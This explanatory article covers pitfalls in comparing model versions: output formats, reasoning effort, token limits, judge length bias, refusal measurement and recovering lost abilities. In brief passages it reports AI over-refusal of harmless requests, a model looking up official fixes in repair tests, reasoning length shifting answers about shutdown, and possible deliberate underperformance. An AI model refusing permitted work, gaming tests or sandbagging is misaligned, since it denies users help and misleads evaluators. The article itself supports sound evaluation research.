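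Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4.1 solved 98.5% of puzzles about which of seven people ends up holding which ball after a series of swaps when it answered in free text, but only 85.9% in JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% in free text on a similar task in Fan's study and lost 24 points with structured output. The GPT-4.1 result contradicts Fan's rule of thumb that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it, and GPT-4o-mini's loss came right at that threshold.

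The amount of formatting also affects scores. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the two-field record and 42.3% with the long one. Yuan and colleagues used a two-field record throughout, so they might have found little effect even on harder questions. But a short record can also lower scores if it leaves no space for working. When Fan asked for a record containing only the answer, GPT-4o's score fell to 17.0%.

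Format can also change replies without making them wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested models on requests with many acceptable answers, such as naming a tree. Asking for a structured format made the answers less varied overall. Considered individually, six of the 44 models showed a clear change, all toward the most common answers. An accuracy score can't detect this change, but someone who uses a model for ideas could reasonably call it a decline.

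### Applying this to two versions of a model

Updating or switching models can break software that reads their replies. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study of format restrictions, reports that this happened repeatedly in the researchers' own applications, because each model may prefer its own format. The remedy is to save the raw replies from both versions and score them all with one lenient program. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they removed the code fences from GPT-4's programs. The scoring program shouldn't be tailored to one version's habits, and someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

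Re-scoring can't undo a format tax, because the model has already done its reasoning under the format. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, both solved between 88% and 89% of mathematics problems in free text. When constrained decoding forced both into XML with the same prompt, the older model scored 86.7% and the newer one 29.5%. The newer model had often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", so even a lenient scorer would find no answer in those replies.

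The researchers suspect that OpenAI used mainly JSON when training the newer model to produce structured output. Training plausibly matters here, because Schall and de Melo found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that constrained decoding often helps models that have only been pretrained and often hurts models tuned to follow instructions. An update that only fine-tunes a model could therefore change how well it handles a format.

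To detect this, a tester has to give both versions the same questions both in free text and in the required format, with a token limit high enough that replies don't get cut off. The part of the change that appears only under the format is then:

(new − old, in the format) − (new − old, in free text)

For the two OpenAI models, the change was −57.2 points in XML and +0.7 in free text, a difference of about −58 points. Almost all of the gap between the two models in XML comes from how they handle the enforced format.

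Fan ran into the same problem with Sonnet. In one experiment, Sonnet originally scored 93% with the long JSON record but only 60% and 63% in two reruns, while its scores with free reasoning and with shorter records stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was serving the model, which an outsider can't verify. The reruns also make it less certain that JSON output doesn't hurt Sonnet's performance. Anyone who tested only the long JSON prompt would have seen a drop of about 30 points, but the stable free-reasoning score showed that Sonnet could still do the mathematics.

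## Experiments that change only length or reasoning effort

A model can start to produce less text in four ways, not all of which affect accuracy. It may explain less after giving its answer, or write less working before it. A token limit may cut off its replies. Or it may do less of the hidden reasoning that customers pay for, and return a reply that looks the same as before.

### What each kind of shortening does

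A model writes each token from the text before it, so dropping the explanation after an answer can't change the answer. The model does lose a chance to notice and correct a mistake, though, and readers may still want the explanation and rate the reply lower without it.

Working that comes before the answer matters more, because the model can build on what it has already written. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 probably did badly on happy numbers because it left out this working. Qian and He gave three small open-weight models reasoning budgets of 0 to 2,048 tokens (*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, 2026). On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, Tülu-3-8B's error rate was 85.8% with no reasoning, 15.2% with 256 tokens and 12.3% with 2,048. On problems like these, a model may therefore lose very little accuracy if it cuts its working from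 2,000 tokens to 300, but it could lose most of its accuracy if it cuts the remaining 300. On much harder contest problems, the same models failed most of the time even with the largest budget.

Less hidden reasoning can lower accuracy in the same way, but the length of the visible reply won't reveal it. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives an example from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. At low effort, Claude Sonnet used about 10 output tokens on each of two problems from the 2025 contest, but 755 and 1,627 on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. The visible reply was a short final answer in both years, so only the provider's count of billed tokens showed the difference. Moon suspects that the model had seen the 2025 problems before and recalled the answers.

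### Answers that hit a token limit

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models, which can answer with or without thinking first. The thinking and the answer shared one token limit. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% without thinking and 56.9% with it.

Truncation caused most of this gap. The researchers split accuracy into two parts:

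accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

With thinking on, the model finished 37.4% of the problems within the limit and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest, a scoring program searched the unfinished text for an answer and found the right one 31.8% of the time. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. The model wouldn't necessarily get 99% of all the problems right with a higher limit, because the ones it finished were probably easier. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy with thinking on caught up with its accuracy with thinking off.

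A newer and larger model can do worse under the same limit because it thinks for longer:

| GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Thinking replies that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 0.7% |

If a company upgraded from the first model to the second with thinking on and kept the old token limit, accuracy would fall by 38 points. With thinking on, the larger model scored 87.5% when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

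The effect of a token limit also depends on how it is enforced. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports almost no loss on GSM8K with only 256 tokens of thinking, while Qwen3-8B scored 18.0% at that limit in the test by Nie and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the 2026 paper used budget forcing, which ends the thinking at the limit and then makes the model answer, instead of cutting off the whole reply.

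### Less reasoning from the same model

The effort setting lets researchers vary how much a model reasons while keeping the model, questions and prompts fixed. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They ran the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times each and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond four times each, and set a generous limit of 128,000 tokens per reply.

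| Accuracy by effort setting | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, GPQA | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

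GPT-5.6-luna's AIME score varied by 71 points without any change to its weights. A provider that lowers the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in its coding tool in 2026, can therefore cause a large drop in scores.

Sonnet 5 did slightly better with reasoning turned off than at low effort. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it appears on both tests. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off can still write its working in the visible reply.

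Effort matters less when a task is easy for the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.6 points between low and extra-high effort, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points from higher effort. But strong models also depend on effort on hard tasks. On 210 data-analysis tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low effort, 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra high.

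As with version updates, a higher average can hide losses on particular questions. When Sun and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Inkling, an open-weight model, from low to medium, it solved 16 more GPQA questions overall, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. But it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low effort. Random variation could explain some of these losses.

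Effort can also change how a model approaches a task. On 44 software-repair tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. But the project history in the test environment could contain the official fix, and the model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from looking up the answer, though higher effort may still have a modest benefit that is hard to detect with so few tasks, each run only once.

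### When shorter output is as good or better

More reasoning can make answers worse. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures from inside simulated physics equipment and asked them to infer a sequence of six hidden operations. On the same 200 questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

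Gemini's score fell from 31 correct answers to 16. Even if the two sets of correct answers had no questions in common, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time. The output limit was the same at both settings, so some longer attempts may have reached it before finishing, although the researchers used a follow-up request to complete missing answers.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. Each question in one set of 2,500 mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% with extended reasoning. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer but then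 returned to the irrelevant numbers. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

Asking a model to be brief can also improve its accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) took 115 problems on which small open-weight models had done better than large ones and asked for short replies, such as fewer than 50 words for a mathematics problem. The four larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three smaller models' fell by 3.1 points. Accuracy declined in both groups when he asked for the answer alone, so some written working was still useful.

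The 26-point gain is probably inflated, because Hakim picked problems that large models tended to get wrong, and almost any change to the prompt will turn some of those wrong answers right. The experiment is good evidence that a short reply can be better than a long one, but it doesn't show how much a brevity instruction would help on ordinary questions.

Training can also shorten a model's working with little loss of accuracy. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5-4B was trained further on its own correct solutions to make it more concise. The new version used 57% as many tokens, and its accuracy changed by −0.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +0.9. The same method cut only 1–4% of the tokens from Olmo-3-7B-Think, which was already terse. The concise Qwen model may have lost a little accuracy on 600 other questions, where it scored 2.7 points lower when the majority answer from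 four attempts was used, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

### How length affects ratings

In many tests of chat models, a person or another language model compares two replies and picks the better one, without an answer key. Both kinds of judge tend to favor longer replies, so a model that starts writing shorter replies can lose more comparisons without getting more answers wrong.

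AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model judges replies against those of a baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues told the baseline, a version of GPT-4, to be concise. Its win rate against its own normal replies fell from 50% to about 23%. When they told it to be verbose, its win rate rose to about 64%. The model's ability did not change, although some concise replies may have left out things a reader would want.

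To correct for this, they introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both replies were equally long. It comes from a regression, a statistical fit that separates the influence of several factors. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = difference in quality + b × difference in length

The number b describes how strongly the judge favors length. The regression can estimate b because the length gap between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. Setting that gap to zero gives the adjusted win rate. With this correction, the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 scored about 42% and 52%, much closer to 50% than before.

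Suppose a new version of a model wins 40% of its comparisons with the old version, and its replies are half as long. Its odds of winning are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the regression's estimated effect of being half as long is to multiply a reply's odds by 0.6, the odds at equal length are 0.67 ÷ 0.6, or 1.11. That is a win rate of about 53%, so the new version is slightly ahead after the adjustment, even though it looks clearly worse in the raw votes.

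Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, introduced a similar correction called style control in August 2024. Its regression includes reply length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, so it also adjusts for formatting. The site, later renamed LMArena, has since made the style-controlled ranking its default.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval's prompts, sometimes without the length correction. Qian and He had a newer model judge the replies and scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, without adjusting for length. Tülu-3-8B's average score rose from 0.020 to 0.728 after it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Its accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 58.8% to 85.8%, so the model did improve, but longer replies could account for part of the much larger jump on AlpacaEval.

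Adjusting for length removes a real advantage if longer replies win because they include a warning or a step that the reader needs. The method also needs the two models' replies to overlap in length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the same idea to accuracy, fitting one shared curve for length and a fixed difference between two models. One of its models, Qwen3.5-4B, never used fewer than a few hundred tokens, even when one token would have been enough. For such a model, the regression's estimates of accuracy with very short replies are only extrapolations.

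Some automatic scores favor short replies. ROUGE-L precision measures how much of a reply's wording matches a reference answer, so removing words that don't match raises it. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), asking the small model Gemma-2-2b for brief answers raised this score from 16.0 to 30.1, but that doesn't mean more of the answers were correct.

### Comparing versions at the same effort and length

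A tester can check whether a new version that gives shorter replies has lost ability by running both versions on the same questions at several effort settings. As in the format test, few replies should reach the token limit, and the token count should include hidden reasoning. The tester can then plot accuracy against the average number of tokens to get a curve for each version.

If the two curves coincide, both versions do equally well with the same amount of reasoning. A lower score at the default setting then means only that the new version reasons less by default, and raising the effort should restore the old score. If the new curve is lower at every length, including the longest, shorter output can't explain the loss. If it is lower at short lengths but reaches the same score at longer ones, the new version can still solve the problems but needs more tokens.

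The same effort setting can mean different things on different models, so matching the names isn't enough. *Argo-Bench* notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high effort as high, while Kimi K3 treats medium as high. Defaults can also differ between models, including between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The steps between settings can be very uneven as well. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, going from high to extra-high effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's median output from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens. Most of its improvement came in that one step, so a comparison at high effort would have missed it.

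Researchers can also draw a curve by imposing token limits. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) did this for six models, with limits from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens, and found that models with shorter reasoning tended to lose less accuracy as the limit tightened. Such a curve is useful to a customer who has to work within a fixed limit. It is a poorer guide to ability, because a model cut off partway to the right answer can be counted as wrong. *Concise-9B* reduces this problem by also giving credit if the model's latest provisional answer at the limit was correct.

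One number can summarize the curve and still show the effect of length. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* uses the smallest token budget at which a model reaches 95% of its accuracy without a limit and stays there at all larger budgets. If that budget rises after an update while accuracy without a limit stays the same, the new version needs more reasoning to reach the same accuracy. Such a budget doesn't always exist. On AIME, some attempts never settled on an answer, and accuracy didn't level off at any budget.

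When there is no answer key, the tester can compare pairs of replies of similar length or use the regression. Tests of dispositions need the same care, because Gema and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning also changed some models' answers to questions about being shut down.

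## Tests that measure refusals

A refusal is weak evidence about whether a model could have answered the question. If a new version refuses more often, a tester needs to know why, and whether the model should have answered those requests.

### Kinds of non-answer

People use the word "refusal" for several different things. A model may decline because a request looks dangerous, because it lacks the information to answer, or because it avoids giving opinions, as GPT-4 did with most poll questions in June 2023. It may give only part of what the user wanted or offer something else instead. A filter outside the model may also block the request.

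Refusals on safety grounds and admissions of ignorance can look almost the same. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests, such as how to find the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and how to find a real person's private number. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six small open-weight models to separate requests the models declined from similar ones they answered. Classifiers trained on the safety cases were 80–86% accurate on the ignorance cases, but those trained on the ignorance cases were only 58–63% accurate on the safety cases, where guessing would get 50%. The two kinds of refusal seem to share part of a mechanism, so an update that makes a model more cautious about harm could plausibly also make it admit ignorance more often.

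Declining can also be the right answer. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired questions with documents that models had to answer from, then edited some of these pairs so that the documents no longer supported an answer. They sorted the defects into six types, including contradictions, missing facts and requests for an opinion, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful. A model scored a point only if it declined for the right reason.

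A second benchmark named *RefusalBench* shows how much the refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests and had AI judges sort the replies. About 53% were full answers, 16% gave partial help and 30% declined or dodged the task. Most of the rest had no real content. The refusal rate is therefore 30% if only clear refusals count, and 47% if anything short of full help counts.

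Filter blocks can be as common as the model's own refusals. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). With Claude Opus 5, a filter blocked 794 of the prompts and the model declined 790. A single refusal rate would combine the two, but the provider can loosen a filter without changing the model, and a block doesn't show whether the model would have refused. In the protein-design study, four Claude models appeared to refuse 15 clearly harmful requests every time, but all of those refusals were filter blocks, so the result doesn't show what the models would have written.

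### How testers detect refusals

The cheapest way to detect refusals is to search each reply for fixed phrases such as "I cannot". Testers can also train a classifier on labeled examples, ask a general-purpose language model to judge each reply, or have people read the replies.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, labeled replies to 450 prompts by hand and compared the labels with two automatic methods. Pairs of human readers agreed on 94–98% of replies, depending on the model. The automatic methods were much less reliable:

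| Share of replies labeled as full or partial refusals | By hand | Fixed phrases | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt, harmless prompts | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, harmless prompts | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful prompts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B with safety instructions, harmful prompts | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |

The phrase search counted a helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by saying sorry for the loss. It also missed refusals that used phrases not on its list. The GPT-4 judge missed most partial refusals and declined to classify 11 replies because their content was so harmful. Both methods ranked the models in much the same order as the human readers, but some of their refusal rates were off by almost 30 points.

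Later comparisons found closer agreement. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase search with their AI judges on 150 replies, and the two agreed on 97.3%. The four disagreements were all hedged refusals that the phrase search missed. Jordan used two judge models from different companies and counted a reply as a refusal only if both labeled it as one. On 89 replies where the judges agreed, a human reader agreed with them 91% of the time. In seven of the eight errors, the judges had counted a helpful reply as declined. The error rate on ordinary replies is probably lower, because Jordan mostly sampled replies that were hard to judge.

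Some replies withhold help without using a refusal phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned small models on safety examples that kept the explanation for a refusal but left out the apology. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. A search for refusal phrases would probably count that reply as compliance.

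A detector can also work well on one version of a model and badly on the next. GPT-4's refusals shrank from a paragraph to a one-sentence apology between March and June 2023, so a phrase list written for one version might miss refusals from the other. As with output format, the fix is to label saved replies from both versions with one method and check a sample by hand.

### Harmless prompts and harmful look-alikes

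A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. XSTest therefore has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts for contrast. For example, one harmless prompt is about killing a Python process, and its harmful counterpart is about killing a person. The harmless prompts measure over-refusal, which means declining a request the model should have answered.

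| Full refusals on XSTest, labeled by hand | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 points |
| Llama 2 | 14.0% | 97.5% | 83.5 points |
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% | 61.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 points |

Both Mistral-7B and Llama 2 refused more of the harmful prompts with a system prompt that stressed safety. Mistral mostly got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, since its refusals rose by 64 points on the harmful prompts and 9 points on the harmless ones. Llama 2 already refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so its refusals rose by only 2 points on those, but they rose by 24 points on the harmless ones. A tester who used only the harmful prompts would have counted both changes as improvements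 in safety.

The same problem affects current models. In the protein-design study, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused the 15 clearly harmful requests every time. But Kimi also refused about 95% of the main set. A third of that set was about ordinary human proteins, so Kimi must have refused more than four-fifths of these harmless requests. Grok's refusal rate was about 79 points higher on the riskiest third of the main set than on the safest third, the largest gap of any model. For Claude Opus 4.7, this gap was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at catching the riskiest requests. But these main-set requests described legitimate research on dangerous organisms, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them.

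Comparing versions of a model also requires the refusal rates on both harmless and toxic prompts. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 on harmless prompts that other models often refused. The refusal rate was 57.4% for the March 2023 snapshot, 38.4% for June 2023 and 12.7% for January 2024. But the last snapshot also refused only 62% of toxic prompts, and the researchers judged it less safe. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, so most models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones. This trade-off isn't fixed, since GPT-4 refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 snapshot and was much safer on the toxic ones.

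OR-Bench is far larger than XSTest, with 80,000 prompts meant to be harmless, a hard subset of about 1,000 of them, and 600 toxic prompts. A language model wrote the 80,000 by rewording harmful prompts, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The paper's example of the error rate implies that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed, or as many as 1,400, may be harmful. These could be overrepresented in the hard subset, which contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused, so some of the "over-refusals" there may be correct.

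Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) lowered this risk in *FalseReject* by having people check about 1,100 test prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one model had refused it, so the set is hard by design. The same group of models refused an average of 40% of FalseReject's prompts, 12% of XSTest's and 6% of OR-Bench's. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the name of the test. These sets also get easier over time as developers fix the refusals the tests reveal, and Jordan found that by August 2026 current models refused very few prompts in the older sets.

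Over-refusal is still common in sensitive fields. In a test that comes with *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening biological designs, models had to screen 200 sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of the 100 harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Filters also block harmless prompts. With Opus 5, they blocked 794 prompts, including 517 of the 5,914 that the test sets label harmless (about 9%). Ordinary users would see far fewer blocks, because these prompts were written to look suspicious.

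### How wording changes refusals

A model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the resulting prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and calculated a "confusion" score from differences in how the model processed them. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its other decisions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

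The two models differ less than that contrast suggests. The average confusion scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and refusals scoring 0.75 or above counted as severe. Mistral's average is just below the cutoff and Qwen's is about two standard deviations below it, so a modest difference in scores became a hundredfold difference in rates. The study is good evidence that two models with equal refusal rates can refuse in different ways, but its percentages don't measure how often a paraphrase reverses a decision.

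The system prompt can affect refusals more than the wording of the request. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts with five models on 36 of their requests. The two Claude models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three varied by between 27 and 87 points. A provider can change refusals sharply by editing its system prompt without changing the model, so anyone comparing two versions of a model should keep the system prompt fixed.

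### What refusals do to capability scores

Most capability tests count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out, and neither shows what the model could have done. But worst-case limits can still be calculated, as in the invented test where the new version refused 25 of 100 questions, got 60 of the others right, and so had limits of 60 and 85. In general, with N questions, C correct answers and R refusals:

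C ÷ N ≤ accuracy on the full set ≤ (C + R) ÷ N

The distance between the limits is R ÷ N, the refusal rate. Refusals hardly matter in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules and law. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, nine (1.7%). Its average accuracy was 82.4%, against 95.4% for the best models, so refusals can explain only a small part of that gap. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often models invent software packages when they write code, reports refusal rates of 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini, 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the highest of those rates, the limits on a test score would be 31.5 points apart.

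The uncertainty grows when both versions refuse some questions. If the old version refused 10 of the 100 questions and got 75 right, its limits are 75 and 85. The new version's limits are 60 and 85, so the change could be anything from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 10. A tester can sometimes narrow this range. If each question has four options, for example, the new version would get about six of its 25 refused questions right by guessing, which raises its realistic minimum to about 66.

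Comparing the versions only on questions that both answered avoids this uncertainty but leaves out the refused questions. If the new version refuses mostly chemistry questions, for example, the comparison can't detect a loss of ability in chemistry. The set of shared questions also shrinks with every version the tester adds.

Excluding each model's own refusals is worse, because the models are then scored on different items. In the sequence-screening study, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 declined a similar number of sequences, 94 and 89. But Sonnet screened 43 toxin stand-ins and 63 harmless sequences, while Opus screened 29 and 82. A model that labeled every sequence harmless would be 59% accurate on Sonnet's set and 74% accurate on Opus's. *BioFirewall* avoids this problem by reporting separate error rates for toxin stand-ins and harmless sequences, although the sequences a model agreed to screen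 may still have been unusual.

Models sometimes refuse questions they could easily answer. In the document test, GPT-4o declined more than 60% of the questions that it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues built the test by editing questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and their edits to the questions that should still be answered were slight. GPT-4o probably could have answered many of the questions it declined, so counting those refusals as wrong answers would badly understate its ability.

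Training can also change refusals while leaving ability almost unchanged. Kim and Kim fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples along with ordinary instructions. The copy whose safety examples included an apology answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the copy trained without the apology answered 71%. Their average scores on six ability tests were 54.1% and 53.3%, respectively. The second copy complied with slightly more harmful requests on one of two tests, 6% compared with 2%. If a provider added such apologies to its safety examples, users would see many more refusals from a model with about the same ability as before.

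### Limited answers in place of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the approach that replaced this in GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During training, each reply to a safety-related request earns a reward:

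reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply scores 0 however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. The model scores highest by giving the most helpful reply that the safety policy allows.

In one of the paper's examples, a user requests the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the figures when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked how to do it. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the engineering wording, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

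Different tests would score that reply differently. A phrase search would count it as a refusal because it begins with an apology. XSTest would also count it as a full refusal because it only offers alternatives. FalseReject has a category for replies that avoid harm but still engage with the request, and counts these as successes for both harmful and harmless prompts. On FalseReject's harmless prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% when only compliance counted and 99.7% when partial help also counted.

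The new training seems to have made replies more useful without making them less safe. OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and asked outside reviewers to compare their replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's automatic helpfulness scores are harder to interpret because they cover only replies that a grader judged safe, so the two models may be scored on different prompts.

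Other researchers have also moved from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes one such method. A fall in refusals between an older model and a newer one may therefore mean only that the newer model gives limited answers where the older one refused outright. To compare them, a tester can label the saved replies from both models as full answers, limited answers, redirections, bare refusals or filter blocks. The tester also has to check the limited answers for harmful content, because refusal scores and harm scores can disagree, especially after fine-tuning.

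## Testing whether a lost ability can be recovered

If a newer version scores lower, a tester can try to recover the old performance by changing the request, the settings, the scoring or, as a last resort, the weights. If the model reliably succeeds under some reasonable way of asking, it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the methods tried didn't bring the ability out.

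A failed attempt to recover an ability does not prove that the ability is lost. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers trained an open-weight model, Yi-6B, to lose certain knowledge. Changing the prompt or adding examples to it restored none of that knowledge, but retraining brought it back. A recovery attempt may also fail because the model is underperforming on purpose.

An apparent recovery also needs checking, because a model that is asked again only the questions it got wrong will get some of them right, as in Hakim's experiment with short replies. The old version would also fix some of its mistakes on a second try, so both versions need the same treatment at every step, and the loss is explained only to the extent that the gap between their scores narrows. If a clearer prompt adds five points to both scores, the gap stays the same and the prompt explains none of the loss.

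### Recovery without changing the weights

Testers can start with the mildest change, rewording the request. If performance recovers, the update probably changed how the model responds to the original wording. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers changed only the prompt. By emphasizing key words in the question, they recovered about twice as much supposedly removed knowledge as random sampling did. A rewording can mislead if it contains a hint, or if the tester tries many wordings and reports the best one. To avoid the second problem, the tester can choose the wording on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that a surviving ability is little comfort to users if their old prompts no longer elicit it.

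The next step is to loosen the format requirements, for example by letting the model reason first and format afterwards, and to check the software that handles the replies. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that a compressed copy of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, so most of the apparent loss seems to have come from a bug in the first program.

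Lenient scoring can also hide real mistakes. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested Polish language models as agents that look up weather data with software tools. On one set of ten temperature problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0 under strict rules and 7 when answers of the wrong data type were accepted. But the lenient scoring also ignored an extra step in which the model treated a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. The software had rejected that step as malformed, so the mistake never reached the final answer.

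The next thing to test after format is reasoning effort. If a higher setting closes the gap, the new version reasons less by default. This inference can be wrong, though, because in Sun and colleagues' software-repair tests the extra effort mostly helped the model find the official fix.

Worked examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. If they restore the score, the model can do the task once it knows what to produce, although examples can also teach it a simple method. A weak model may just copy them. The instructions in Prejzner's test included a sample sentence saying that it was 7.5°C and raining in Kraków. When a heavily compressed 11-billion-parameter model failed, it often answered without looking anything up, and 18 of those answers followed the pattern of the sample sentence, including 15 that kept the 7.5°C. The answers in the examples should therefore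 differ from the answers to the test questions, so that copied answers are marked wrong.

Sampling repeatedly means asking the same question many times to see whether the right answer ever appears. This rewards luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

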